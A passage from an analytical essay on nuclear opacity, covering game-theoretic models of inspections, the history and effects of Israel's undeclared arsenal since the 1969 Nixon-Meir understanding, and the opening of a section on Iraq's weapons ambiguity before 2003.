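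In this example, opacity suits everyone only within a narrow range of costs. Above about 0.495, weapons cost so much that a normal B may stay unarmed even if it cannot hide them. Baliga and Sjöström accept that A gains nothing from opacity in that case and that the usual argument for inspections is right. Between about 0.44 and 0.495, every type of A prefers opacity. But above about 0.485, a normal B would prefer disclosure, because it would gain more from deterring opportunists when armed than from keeping them in doubt when unarmed.

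If weapons cost less than about 0.44, some of A's opportunists want inspections. Below about 0.41, every B invests regardless, and all of A's opportunists then prefer disclosure, while its hawks and doves gain nothing from either arrangement. The exact limits depend on the numbers chosen, but the benefit to A always disappears if weapons are too expensive to be tempting or so cheap that doubt deters no one from buying them.

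### When A can ask for inspections

Because A's types disagree, a third equilibrium is possible, which Baliga and Sjöström call the mixed inspections equilibrium. In it, A's message affects what B does. A can send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one, which lets B keep its secrets. After a tough message, B always invests and shows its weapons if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, a normal B is less likely to invest, and no type of B admits inspectors.

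Opportunists in the middle of the range send the tough message because they would act on what inspectors find. Doves send the conciliatory message hoping that B will stay unarmed. Hawks send it too, because they intend to attack and would prefer an unarmed victim. B therefore has to allow for the possibility that a conciliatory message may come from the most dangerous type of A.

When the cost of arming is 0.43, only As with *a* between about 0.08 and 0.18, about one in twenty, send the tough message. Normal Bs invest 77 per cent of the time after a conciliatory message. The table compares the overall results.

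| | Opacity | Full disclosure | Mixed inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal B invests** | 81% | 100% | 78% |
| **B ends up armed** | 41% | 50% | 40% |
| **A attacks** | 43% | 41% | 43% |

Every A does at least as well here as under full disclosure, because it can always get the same result by sending the tough message. The equilibrium holds only if, among As that are either hawks or doves, the share of hawks is smaller than the normalised cost of arming. In the example, the share is about 39 per cent, just below the limit of 43 per cent. Above that limit, a conciliatory message would not reassure B, which would arm anyway. Baliga and Sjöström argue that this is less of a problem with nuclear weapons, because few leaders would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to help terrorists.

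They prove that if inspections cost very little, every equilibrium has practically the same results as one of these three. But their theory does not predict which one a pair of countries will reach. Full disclosure and full opacity are both always possible, and which of the two occurs depends on what A has come to expect of B.

### Which assumptions matter?

Without inspectors, A has no information about B's weapons in this model. Real governments spy on each other, and their intelligence is sometimes wrong. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the strong state an intelligence system that is right with a known probability. The weak state can prove that it has no bomb by opening its facilities, but some leaders find this so humiliating that they would rather be attacked.

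In the paper's main example, nine weak states in ten are of this proud kind, and the strong state's intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time. A proud state builds a bomb 82 per cent of the time. Even when it has not built one and the intelligence correctly reports this, the strong state attacks with a probability of 37.5 per cent, because it knows its spies miss one bomb in five and that most states in this position are building one.

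Better intelligence can increase the danger before it reduces it. With the payoffs in that example, the paper's formulas imply that a state that refuses inspection has a bomb 63 per cent of the time when the intelligence is 60 per cent reliable, 82 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent reliable, and 11 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent reliable. Until the intelligence is good enough, improving it makes the strong state more willing to trust an all-clear, which encourages the weak state to build. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which claims that less reliable intelligence never makes building less likely.

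Jelnov and colleagues also change what the strong state wants. Their attacker wants to destroy a bomb and would rather leave an unarmed country alone, while the opportunists in Baliga and Sjöström's model attack only if they believe the country is unarmed. Doubt about whether the country has a bomb may therefore deter an attacker that fears one but provoke an attacker determined to destroy it, so imperfect information alone cannot explain the difference between the two sets of results.

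B also decides only once whether to arm, though Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that a real weapons programme has several steps. Their model leaves out the exposed period before the weapons are ready, when opacity may be most useful or most dangerous. It also doesn't account for a reputation built up over several crises.

A 25 per cent chance that a government arms can arise even if governments don't decide at random whether to build nuclear weapons. Suppose each government knows how much weapons would cost it, but A does not. Governments with low costs arm and the rest don't, so each makes a definite choice while A faces the same uncertainty as before.

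B has one audience in the model, whereas Hummel's country has two. Several big powers might also disagree about whether to demand inspections, a case Baliga and Sjöström leave for later work. They also leave out prestige, because weapons bring it only if they are public. If prestige mattered enough, an armed B would reveal its weapons and only unarmed states would stay silent, so silence would show that a state was unarmed.

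The most important assumption is that A cannot commit itself to not attacking. If A could credibly promise not to attack a B that inspectors had found unarmed, a normal B would have no reason to arm. Inspections would then reduce the danger from B's weapons more than opacity does. By letting B refuse inspections, A gives up the information that would tempt it to attack. This is a poor substitute for a promise, because the As with the most to gain from attacking do so anyway.

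### Inspections agreed in advance

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, B decides whether to admit inspectors after learning whether it has weapons. Most countries commit to inspections beforehand by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept them. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, point out that 190 countries had joined and only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside the treaty. They ask why so many weak states would give up opacity, and why the major powers would urge them to, if it were so useful to both sides.

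The analysis compares a game in which A cannot see whether B has armed with one in which A can see this. B is either a normal state, which wants weapons only for use in a war, or a motivated one, which also values having them in peacetime. Arming always succeeds. A can attack, do nothing or offer B a payment to give up its weapons.

In a hypothetical example, half of all Bs are motivated, and a motivated B gains 0.5 from keeping its weapons. B loses 0.2 by arming and 0.4 if it is attacked, but it regains 0.5 in a war if it is armed. A loses 0.4 by attacking an armed B and 0.1 by attacking an unarmed one. If A leaves a motivated B with weapons, A loses 0.9.

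If A cannot see whether B arms, both types of B expect an attack and arm. A then attacks, since it would lose 0.4 by attacking and an average of 0.45 by leaving B alone. If A can see whether B arms, it still attacks an armed B but has no reason to attack an unarmed one. B would end up with −0.1 if it armed and 0 if it did not, so neither type arms and there is no war.

Inspections work so well in this model because A gains nothing by attacking an unarmed country. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, opportunists would attack such a country, so inspections lead B to arm. This difference in assumptions explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Inspections protect a weaker state if the stronger one wants only to keep it from having weapons, but they expose it if the stronger one has other reasons to attack, such as taking territory or removing the government.

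Benson and Wen do find one set of conditions under which doubt works better. Suppose A would lose only 0.45 if a motivated B had weapons, and weapons win back 0.7 in a war. If A cannot see what B does, only motivated Bs arm. On average, A would lose 0.25 by attacking and 0.225 by leaving B alone, so it does nothing. With inspections, an armed B is probably motivated. A would lose 0.45 by leaving a motivated B alone, more than the 0.4 it would lose by attacking. A therefore attacks armed Bs two-thirds of the time, and one normal B in eight arms.

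A normal B arms, even though A would leave it alone if it stayed unarmed, because an armed B ends up with 0.1 after an attack (0.7 − 0.4 − 0.2), compared with 0 from staying unarmed and at peace. Few governments can expect to gain from being attacked by a much stronger power, so Benson and Wen's case for deterrence by doubt is even weaker than they suggest when they call its conditions restrictive.

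They conclude overall that inspections lead to peace and fewer weapons in "most states of the world". They reach this conclusion by dividing the possible combinations of costs and benefits into six regions and comparing the two games in each. Opacity makes war less likely in only one region. The comparison shows that deterrence by doubt needs special conditions, but not how rare those conditions are, because it doesn't measure how many real disputes fall into each region.

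Doubt might still be useful in bargaining. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2011) shows that state A may pay state B to disarm verifiably even when A doesn't know whether B is armed. If B were sure of being paid, it would save the cost of arming, but A would not pay if it knew B was unarmed. So A pays only some of the time, and B arms only some of the time.

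When Benson and Wen added inspections, they found that A was at least as likely to pay as without them. Under some conditions A always pays, because it can see that there are weapons to buy. However, both types of B then arm to collect the money, including normal ones that have no other use for the weapons. Fewer states end up armed, but more have spent money on arming. Benson and Wen compare these payments with the civilian nuclear assistance that treaty members receive, on which the International Atomic Energy Agency spent $114 million in 2010. The comparison is loose, since countries can receive this help without first building a weapon.

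Benson and Wen give India before its 1998 nuclear tests as their example of a state that met the conditions for deterrence by doubt. India wanted the status of a nuclear power and had two nuclear neighbours, and the United States did not press it to reveal the details of its programme. These facts are consistent with the model, but Benson and Wen infer what each side valued partly from how it behaved, so the case illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

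Israel is harder to fit into Baliga and Sjöström's model. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a blog note on Sjöström's presentation of the paper at a Columbia University seminar, considers a state that arms but hides its weapons to avoid provoking reluctant attackers. The note's author could not see who those attackers would be in Israel's case. And if Israel is armed, as almost everyone believes, doubt has not replaced its weapons.

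## How does Israel's nuclear opacity work, and what has it achieved?

The main effect of Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons is diplomatic. Almost nobody doubts that Israel has them, so the policy can do little to deter enemies by keeping them uncertain. For more than half a century, it has let the United States avoid treating Israel as a nuclear-armed state and given Israel's neighbours a reason not to respond to it as one. American documents show how officials came to this arrangement, although historians have found no record of the meeting that settled it.

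### Dimona and the American visits

Israel secretly began building its nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. In early 1960, American diplomats noticed the construction from an Israeli helicopter. Their escort from the Finance Ministry told them it was a textile factory, according to *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. US intelligence identified the site in December 1960, and a few months later the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons within the decade.

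The Kennedy and Johnson administrations arranged yearly visits by inspectors from the US Atomic Energy Commission to check that Israel was not building a bomb. Twice, after deliberately shortened tours, the inspectors reported no sign of weapons work at Dimona, though US intelligence remained suspicious, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. They never found the underground plant where Israel made plutonium for weapons. Israeli officials walled off its lift before the inspectors arrived, according to a 2024 Israeli documentary that includes interviews with a former intelligence chief, released after his death.

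The American government was slow to learn how far Israel's nuclear program had advanced. Cohen writes that Israel improvised two or possibly three nuclear devices on the eve of the Six-Day War of June 1967. His evidence is an anonymous Israeli source, a guarded passage in the memoir of a former head of weapons development, and an interview with Yitzhak Ya'akov, an officer who drew up a plan to explode a device in the Sinai desert if Israel faced destruction. Israel has never confirmed any of this. If Cohen is right, six years of visits had failed to correct a basic mistake by the State Department, which still held at the end of 1967 that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon".

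### Two readings of "introduce"

Since the mid-1960s Israel had promised that it would not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a US assistant secretary of defense, tried to find out what this meant. He was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, and hoped to use the sale to get Israel to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Warnke thought that a country introduced nuclear weapons by having them. Rabin replied that it did so only if it also tested them and declared them publicly.

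Warnke later said that this answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb (Cohen and Burr, 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). Much like a buyer in the theory of unraveling, he took Rabin's refusal to rule out possession as a sign of possession. The inference was reasonable but not proof, because a country that only wanted to keep its options open might have argued as Rabin did.

Israeli officials later adopted a third reading for their own use. A committee under Tzvi Zur, a former chief of staff, decided that the promise required Israel to keep its weapons unassembled, with the nuclear cores held apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. In his account of the committee, Cohen cites personal knowledge, which nobody else can check, and published testimony by Zur.

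| Reading | What would break the promise | What Israel could hold in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Warnke, 1968** | Possessing nuclear weapons | No weapons |
| **Rabin, 1968** | Testing weapons and declaring them | A complete arsenal |
| **Israeli practice after 1969, according to Cohen** | Assembling weapons | The parts of an arsenal |

Under the third reading, Israel technically had only the ability to produce nuclear weapons within hours, so its leaders could repeat the promise without telling an outright lie, even by a standard close to Warnke's.

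### The 1969 review

Soon after Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, his officials warned him that Israel was close to having usable nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought it might have nuclear weapons and missiles within the year. Joseph Sisco, who handled the Middle East at the State Department, suspected a "last wire" approach, in which Israel would prepare every component and leave only final assembly and testing undone. In April the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a top-secret review called National Security Study Memorandum 40, or NSSM 40. He left the US arms control agency and the commission whose inspectors visited Dimona out of the review.

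The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and promise privately not to produce nuclear weapons, but State wanted to begin with persuasion while Defense wanted firmer demands from the start. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned in a memo that a failure to use American leverage would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Cohen and Burr describe the memo in the National Security Archive's *Don’t Like That Israel Has the Bomb?*.

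Even Packard did not expect Israel to give up its entire nuclear programme. At a meeting in June he suggested that the United States could accept a secret research programme if Israel signed the treaty and agreed not to deploy weapons. A CIA representative there said that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. An options paper prepared for Nixon in July dismissed ending the programme as unrealistic and proposed stopping Israel from "assembling completed explosive devices" instead.

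The obvious way to put pressure on Israel was to withhold the Phantom jets, which it had not yet received, but by mid-July Nixon was "leery" of doing so. When Packard and Elliot Richardson, the undersecretary of state, met Rabin on 29 July, they could therefore only ask whether Israel would sign the treaty, whether "non-introduction" meant that it would not possess nuclear weapons, and whether it would hold back its Jericho missile for three years. Rabin gave them no facts about the programme. He justified this by saying that the inspections at Dimona, which had missed the plutonium plant, already gave Washington "a close look at what Israel is doing in the nuclear field".

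Kissinger had meanwhile suggested a different aim in a long memo that Nixon may never have received. He wrote that the United States might really want to "keep Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming an established international fact". On this view, Washington could tolerate the weapons as long as no government had to admit that they existed.

### What did Nixon and Meir agree?

Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. State Department officials had told him that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Nixon later said he had dictated a record of the conversation, but nobody has found it, and Meir never disclosed what they discussed. Historians have had to rely on what others wrote down and what the two governments did next.

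| Claim about the understanding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nixon asked Israel not to introduce nuclear weapons visibly and not to begin testing. | Documented at second hand. Kissinger reported it in writing that autumn, but he had not been in the room. |
| Meir told Nixon that Israel had nuclear weapons or could build them. | Inferred. Nixon said in 1992 that he had known for certain, but he would not reveal his source. |
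| Nixon agreed to end the Dimona visits and to stop pressing Israel to sign the treaty. | Inferred mainly from later events. The visits ended and so did the pressure. |
| Israel had decided not to sign the treaty. | Documented. Rabin told Kissinger so on 23 February 1970, and Kissinger recorded it. |

Rabin answered the July questions in October. Asked whether Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, he said that it would not "become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could possess nuclear weapons without becoming a nuclear power, and Rabin replied only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger still advised Nixon to accept the answer, explaining that it sounded enough like the treaty's language to put "on our internal record a rationale for standing down".

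The message of February 1970 is the best evidence that the treaty came up when Nixon and Meir met in September. Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of that conversation, he wanted the president to know that "Israel has no intention to sign the NPT". He also asked for an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger promised only to pass the message on. American officials who did not know what Nixon had accepted kept trying to restart the visits to Dimona.

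Cohen and Burr have become more confident about the meeting than the new evidence warrants. In 2006 they called their account of what Meir probably told Nixon informed speculation. By 2014 they wrote that the two leaders "made a secret deal", although the papers released that year concerned the debate among officials, not the meeting itself. A deal is still the most plausible explanation, because both governments have behaved ever since as though they had made one. It is less clear whose idea it was. According to The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity?*, Cohen's 2010 book credits the Americans with the idea that Israel should not openly confirm the bomb. But ten months before the meeting, Rabin had offered Warnke the reading of "introduce" on which the deal depended.

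### How the two governments keep silent

Israel has never declared an arsenal or acknowledged a nuclear test. It keeps the archives of its atomic energy commission sealed, and some of the history may never have been written down. When war broke out in October 1973, Shalheveth Freier, who headed the commission, ordered his staff to stop communicating in writing.

Israeli censorship allows journalists to report that their country has nuclear weapons only if they attribute the information to foreign sources. For example, the Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*, published on 25 November 2026, gave an estimate of 90 warheads, credited it to American researchers, called the arsenal "suspected" and noted that Israel had not confirmed the figure. The rule keeps little from Israeli readers, but it prevents Israeli newspapers from vouching for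 the information. The authorities also threatened to arrest Cohen after his first book on the subject for allegedly publishing secrets, a dispute he has since resolved.

The most damaging leak came in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs and data to the *Sunday Times*. An Israeli court later jailed him for 18 years. His evidence persuaded most of the world that Israel had a small but advanced nuclear weapons programme, but Cohen judges that the leak had little political effect. Israel could punish Vanunu without saying what secrets he had revealed, and no foreign government insisted that it do so.

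American silence is just as important. "Israel alone could not have maintained this policy over decades without the United States," Cohen told the Washington Post, as reported in Ynet's *Democratic congressmen demand Trump break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal*. US officials do not declassify documents that would confirm that their government knows of Israeli weapons. One important exception is a 1974 intelligence estimate, public since 2008, which concluded that Israel had already produced them. A year after the estimate, the State Department refused to endorse the CIA's conclusion even in a classified congressional hearing.

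Israeli governments have repeatedly checked that the understanding still holds. When Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, Israel asked Kissinger to brief him personally. The Israeli journalist Aluf Benn has reported that in 1998 Bill Clinton signed a letter promising sympathy for Israel's "strategic deterrence capabilities", a phrase that omits the word "nuclear" even though the letter was secret. *The Obama-Netanyahu Meeting* (Cohen and Perkovich, 2009) describes the letter as a reassurance that the 1969 accord remained valid.

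Individual officials have sometimes been less careful. At his 2006 confirmation hearing as US defense secretary, Robert Gates listed Israel among the nuclear powers surrounding Iran. In November 2023 an Israeli minister, Amichai Eliyahu, suggested that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was an option. These remarks strengthened the already nearly universal belief that Israel has nuclear weapons, but neither the US nor the Israeli government treated them as an announcement.

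### Why acknowledgement matters when everyone already believes

Many governments can believe that Israel has nuclear weapons without having to act on that belief. Their intelligence services can count Israeli warheads in private while the governments say in public that the matter is unconfirmed. After an official acknowledgement, they could no longer say this. Legislators, rivals and voters could cite the acknowledgement, and each government would have to explain what it intended to do.

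Amendments to the Foreign Assistance Act by Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn ban economic and military aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons, according to a 2020 article by Desmond Tutu quoted in Husseini's *Rubio Refuses to Address Threat of Israel's Nuclear Weapons*. A US president who acknowledged Israel's arsenal might therefore have to cut off aid, ask Congress for an exemption or defend a decision not to apply the law. Disclosure would also revive questions about the programme's origins. In 1965 American officials found that hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium were missing from a plant in Pennsylvania, and some in US intelligence argued that it had gone to Israel.

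Washington has overcome similar difficulties before. Congress passed an exemption for India, and presidents used waivers for Pakistan. The legal risk may also shrink if Israel receives less American aid for those laws to stop. In November 2026 President Donald Trump said the United States might end nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel at the end of the year.

Star's *ABD'li vekillerden Tel Aviv mektubu* reports that Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, told a Turkish news agency that other countries in the region could base legal arguments against Israel on an American admission that it has nuclear weapons. He said the admission would have little effect on power politics or on decisions about seeking nuclear weapons. If he is right, military planners already take Israel's weapons into account, and opacity mostly benefits diplomats and politicians.

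This explains why the policy survived Vanunu's disclosures. It depends on governments withholding official confirmation, which a technician's leak cannot provide. It also explains why rivals do not assume from Israel's silence that it is weak, although they would in Milgrom's market. They have other evidence that Israel is strong.

Israel's opacity leaves outsiders much less certain about the strength of its nuclear arsenal than about its existence. In November 2026, Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists kept their estimate at about 90 warheads. Israel National News' *Study* reports that another group's estimate of Israel's plutonium, 800 to 1,000 kilograms, would be enough for 160 to 250. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle chose the lower figure because Israel probably keeps some plutonium in reserve and has a limited number of missiles and aircraft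 to carry weapons. Outsiders also cannot tell what Israel is building at Dimona, where satellite images show the largest construction project in decades. The Arms Control Association's *Construction Detected at Israeli Nuclear Weapons Site* (2025) reports that all seven experts the Associated Press consulted in 2025 linked the project to the weapons programme, and three thought it was a new reactor.

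### Has the policy deterred attacks?

Israel's nuclear capability was an open secret by 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Steinberg (2000), in *Parameters of Stable Deterrence in a Proliferated Middle East*, attributes this failure of deterrence to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, who considered continued Israeli occupation of the Sinai worse than the risks of war. The Egyptian and Syrian armies were trying to recover land that Israel had taken in 1967, while Israeli leaders had kept their nuclear weapons as insurance against destruction. The attack showed that undeclared weapons could not protect occupied territory, but it did not show that they were worthless as insurance.

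Israel apparently did not use its nuclear weapons to send a signal during the war either. On 7 October, with Israeli forces in retreat, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing for a possible nuclear demonstration. Meir and other ministers rejected the idea, according to one testimony that Cohen considers credible. The journalist Seymour Hersh has claimed that Israel readied its weapons to force Washington to send military aid. A 2013 study that Cohen co-wrote found that Israel probably took some preparatory steps but meant them as a precaution. There is too little evidence to say whether Egyptian or Syrian leaders limited their advance because they feared nuclear retaliation.

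In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities, hoping to draw Israel into the Gulf War and break up the American-led coalition, but none carried chemical warheads. Steinberg argues that Israeli deterrence was a key factor in Iraq's calculations, and that Israelis regarded ambiguity as successful but in need of reinforcement. However, the United States was also making vague threats, and Sagan could not establish their effect. Iraq faced two nuclear-armed opponents and may also have had technical reasons for restraint, so its decision not to use chemical weapons is weak evidence that either country's policy worked.

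Iranian missiles struck the towns of Dimona and Arad in March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes landed near Israel's main nuclear research facilities but released no radioactivity, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Believing that Israel had nuclear weapons evidently did not stop Iranian leaders from firing conventional missiles at it during a war.

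Steinberg writes that one condition of successful deterrence is clear communication, including about the "red lines" that an enemy must not cross. Opacity makes this difficult, since Israel cannot publicly explain when it would use weapons that it does not admit to having. Even the United States, its closest ally, seems unsure. American officials told the Washington Post that they had often discussed whether an unusually high civilian death toll might lead Israel to use nuclear weapons. Announcing the arsenal would not remove this doubt about Israel's intentions, but it would make the subject easier to discuss.

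No coalition of neighbouring states has invaded Israel since 1973. Fear of its nuclear weapons may be part of the reason, but the peace treaty with Egypt, Israel's conventional forces and American support may also have contributed. Even if the weapons helped, it is hard to see what Israel's silence about them added, because they would presumably deter at least as well if Israel declared them.

### The treaty and the neighbours

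Opacity more plausibly protected Israel from pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After Rabin's message of 1970, the American and Israeli governments largely stopped discussing the treaty, and American diplomats called for universal membership while treating Israel as an exception. In September 2010 they defeated an Egyptian resolution at the International Atomic Energy Agency aimed at Israel's weapons.

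It is uncertain how much of this Israel owes to its silence. Before the Nixon-Meir meeting, Kissinger had told two aides that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. An administration with that attitude might have tolerated an open arsenal. India later tested its weapons openly, and the United States still offered it a nuclear deal in 2006. India's case is only partly comparable, because in 1969 governments were still deciding whether to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and State Department officials feared that the world would blame the United States if Israel became known as a nuclear power. Israel's silence therefore probably mattered more to Washington then than it did a generation later.

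It did not end the pressure altogether. The treaty's 2010 review conference, with American support, called for talks on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The Israeli prime minister's office denounced the decision as "deeply flawed and hypocritical". Israel has stayed away from the conference on such a zone, according to The Jewish Press' *Israel Upgrading its Nuclear Arsenal* (2024).

Defenders of the policy also credit it with discouraging Israel's neighbours from seeking nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement might increase the pressure on other countries in the region to seek them. Cohen and Perkovich made a similar argument about Egypt in 2009. Egypt has not built a bomb, but Iraq tried to, and Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a secret Syrian one in 2007. Israel has also gone to war over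 Iran's nuclear programme. The policy didn't prevent these programmes, though more countries might have started one if Israel had declared its weapons.

Kroenig's argument also depends on why governments arm. If they respond to Israel's actual forces, as Betts suggests, they would learn nothing new from an announcement. But an announcement could matter a good deal if they respond to public humiliation or domestic rivals, since an Egyptian president can ignore a foreign estimate of Israel's arsenal more easily than a speech about it by Israel's prime minister.

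### Control at home

The clearest drawbacks are in Israel itself. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister who started the programme, bypassed most of his cabinet, parliament's oversight system and normal budget procedures. Much of the early money came from outside the state budget. In 1962 he did hold a closed meeting at which a few leaders debated whether to build the army around nuclear weapons, and he chose to keep it conventional. But by 1968–69, according to Cohen, Israel was drifting towards deploying nuclear weapons without any formal cabinet decision, because nobody had decided to stop.

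Secrecy also left it unclear who was in charge. Since 1966 the prime minister had held final authority, while a secret body within the defense ministry ran the weapons project. This worked while one man was both prime minister and defense minister. When Dayan became defense minister in June 1967, at the height of a crisis, officials had to hastily draft a one-page document dividing the powers. During the 1973 war, Dayan or his aide Zur may have had some nuclear components moved to air bases, and Cohen cannot establish whether Meir knew. Keeping the weapons' parts separate at least gave leaders hours to think before anyone could use the weapons.

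Opacity is only partly to blame for this. Ben-Gurion ran the programme in secret before Israel had nuclear weapons, and a declared nuclear power can also hide its procedures from its parliament. But Israel's refusal to acknowledge its weapons makes ordinary remedies harder. Members of parliament can hardly debate in public who may order the use of weapons whose existence the government will not confirm. Israeli officials have amended the rules several times, most recently with help from the attorney general, but the public still cannot read them.

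### Should Israel loosen the policy?

Cohen has argued since at least 2006 that Israel should replace the understanding of 1969. He contends that the present policy deprives citizens of information and influence, leaves a vital programme outside normal government, and invites the charge that the United States has a double standard on nuclear weapons. He proposes that Israel first relax censorship so that journalists can discuss the arsenal without citing foreign sources, while officials continue to say nothing. Israel might fully acknowledge the arsenal in the distant future, after consulting Washington.

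The usual reply is that the policy works and that nobody can reverse an announcement. Cohen accepts part of this. He and Perkovich wrote that forcing Israel to acknowledge its nuclear weapons without a regional peace and an arms control agreement would bring no benefit and would put unwanted pressure on its neighbours. In 2010 he also conceded that most Israelis saw no problem and preferred not to think about the subject. These points count against sudden disclosure imposed from abroad, but they count less against his first step, which is to let Israeli newspapers drop the reference to foreign sources. The newspapers already print the estimates, so this change would give Israel's neighbours little new to respond to.

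Some Israeli strategists want more openness for the opposite reason, to strengthen the threat of nuclear retaliation. An article from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, calls for a prompt but gradual move to "selective nuclear disclosure" in response to Iran and armed groups allied with it. By law, any new Israeli government must now prepare a national security strategy within 150 days of taking office, which gives these strategists an opportunity to argue for the change. Their proposal would do little for democratic control if officials disclosed only what frightened an enemy. Confirming that the weapons exist is also unlikely to deter attackers who already believe in them and strike anyway, as Iran did in March. Stating when Israel would use them might deter more, but it could commit Israel's leaders to a nuclear response they would rather avoid.

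### Does the policy still stand?

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has put more strain on American silence than on Israel's. On 4 May, 30 House Democrats, led by Joaquin Castro of Texas, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked 11 questions, including whether Israel had told the United States its red lines for nuclear use, according to i24NEWS's *30 House Democrats Demand Transparency on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities Amid Iran War* (2026). They argued that the United States could not develop a coherent policy on Iranian and Saudi nuclear programmes while refusing to discuss the weapons of a country fighting beside it. The Arms Control Association's *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes the letter as a rare challenge from Congress, and Cohen said that people had not dared to do this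 before.

Castro asked Rubio in person about Israel's nuclear weapons on 3 June. Rubio replied that most of the world believed Israel had them but that Israel had never said so publicly (Aydogan, 2026, *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for ‘classified’ setting*). He called this silence a feature of American foreign policy and offered a fuller answer in a classified setting. The reply was unusually frank for an American diplomat, but Rubio did not say what his own government knew.

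Israel has not changed its position. In a speech on 14 July, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu mentioned a meeting about a "textile factory" with the head of the atomic energy commission, a joke that relied on his audience knowing what he would not say. In late November, Castro complained that the State Department had referred his questions to the Israeli government. Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* reports that he promised to use the majority's powers in the next Congress to get an answer from his own government. The official policy was still in force on 25 November. Hearings could compel American officials to tell Congress more, but if they testify only behind closed doors, as Rubio proposed, legislators will learn about the arsenal without the United States publicly acknowledging it.

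## Did Saddam Hussein cultivate doubt in order to deter Iran?

Iraq is the reverse of the Israeli case, because the weapons that many governments believed it had did not exist. After American forces invaded in 2003 and found no arsenal of weapons of mass destruction, one explanation that quickly gained support was that Saddam Hussein had deliberately kept other countries uncertain about his weapons to deter Iran from attacking. If so, Iraq tried to deter one war with weapons it did not have, and the uncertainty helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

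There is good evidence that Saddam feared Iran. The evidence that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons is much thinner, and most of it comes from what Iraqi prisoners said after the invasion.

### From secret destruction to invasion

The 1991 Gulf War interrupted Iraq's crash programme to build a nuclear bomb within six months. The UN Security Council then made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and tied the lifting of economic sanctions to Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear one.

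In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly reconstructs what followed, largely from captured Iraqi records. Saddam first told his scientists to resume enriching uranium, but soon changed his mind and ordered officials to destroy the banned weapons in secret and cover up the programmes. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the arms industry, had advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. Iraq's first declarations were therefore false, and the government then tried to make them true by getting rid of whatever contradicted them.

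Iraq kept changing its story as inspectors found more evidence. In July 1995 it admitted to a biological weapons programme but denied having loaded the agents into weapons. On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads for missiles and the crash nuclear programme. Eleven days later an Iraqi security officer hinted that inspectors should look at Kamil's chicken farm. Officials had just filled a henhouse there with boxes of documents so they could hand them over and blame Kamil for hiding them.

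These disclosures did not end the sanctions. Iraq announced on 5 August 1998 that it would stop cooperating with inspectors, and the last of them left on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Inspectors returned only after the Security Council passed Resolution 1441 in November 2002. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, but no weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded in March 2003. Between 2004 and 2011 it recovered nearly 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq, but these were left over from the 1980s.

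### The case for deterrence by doubt

The Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched for weapons after the invasion and published its findings in the 2004 Duelfer report. In the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that Iran was the "pre-eminent motivator" of this policy. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the war of 1980–88 and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will to fight. He also thought his weapons had deterred the American-led coalition from going beyond the liberation of Kuwait in 1991.

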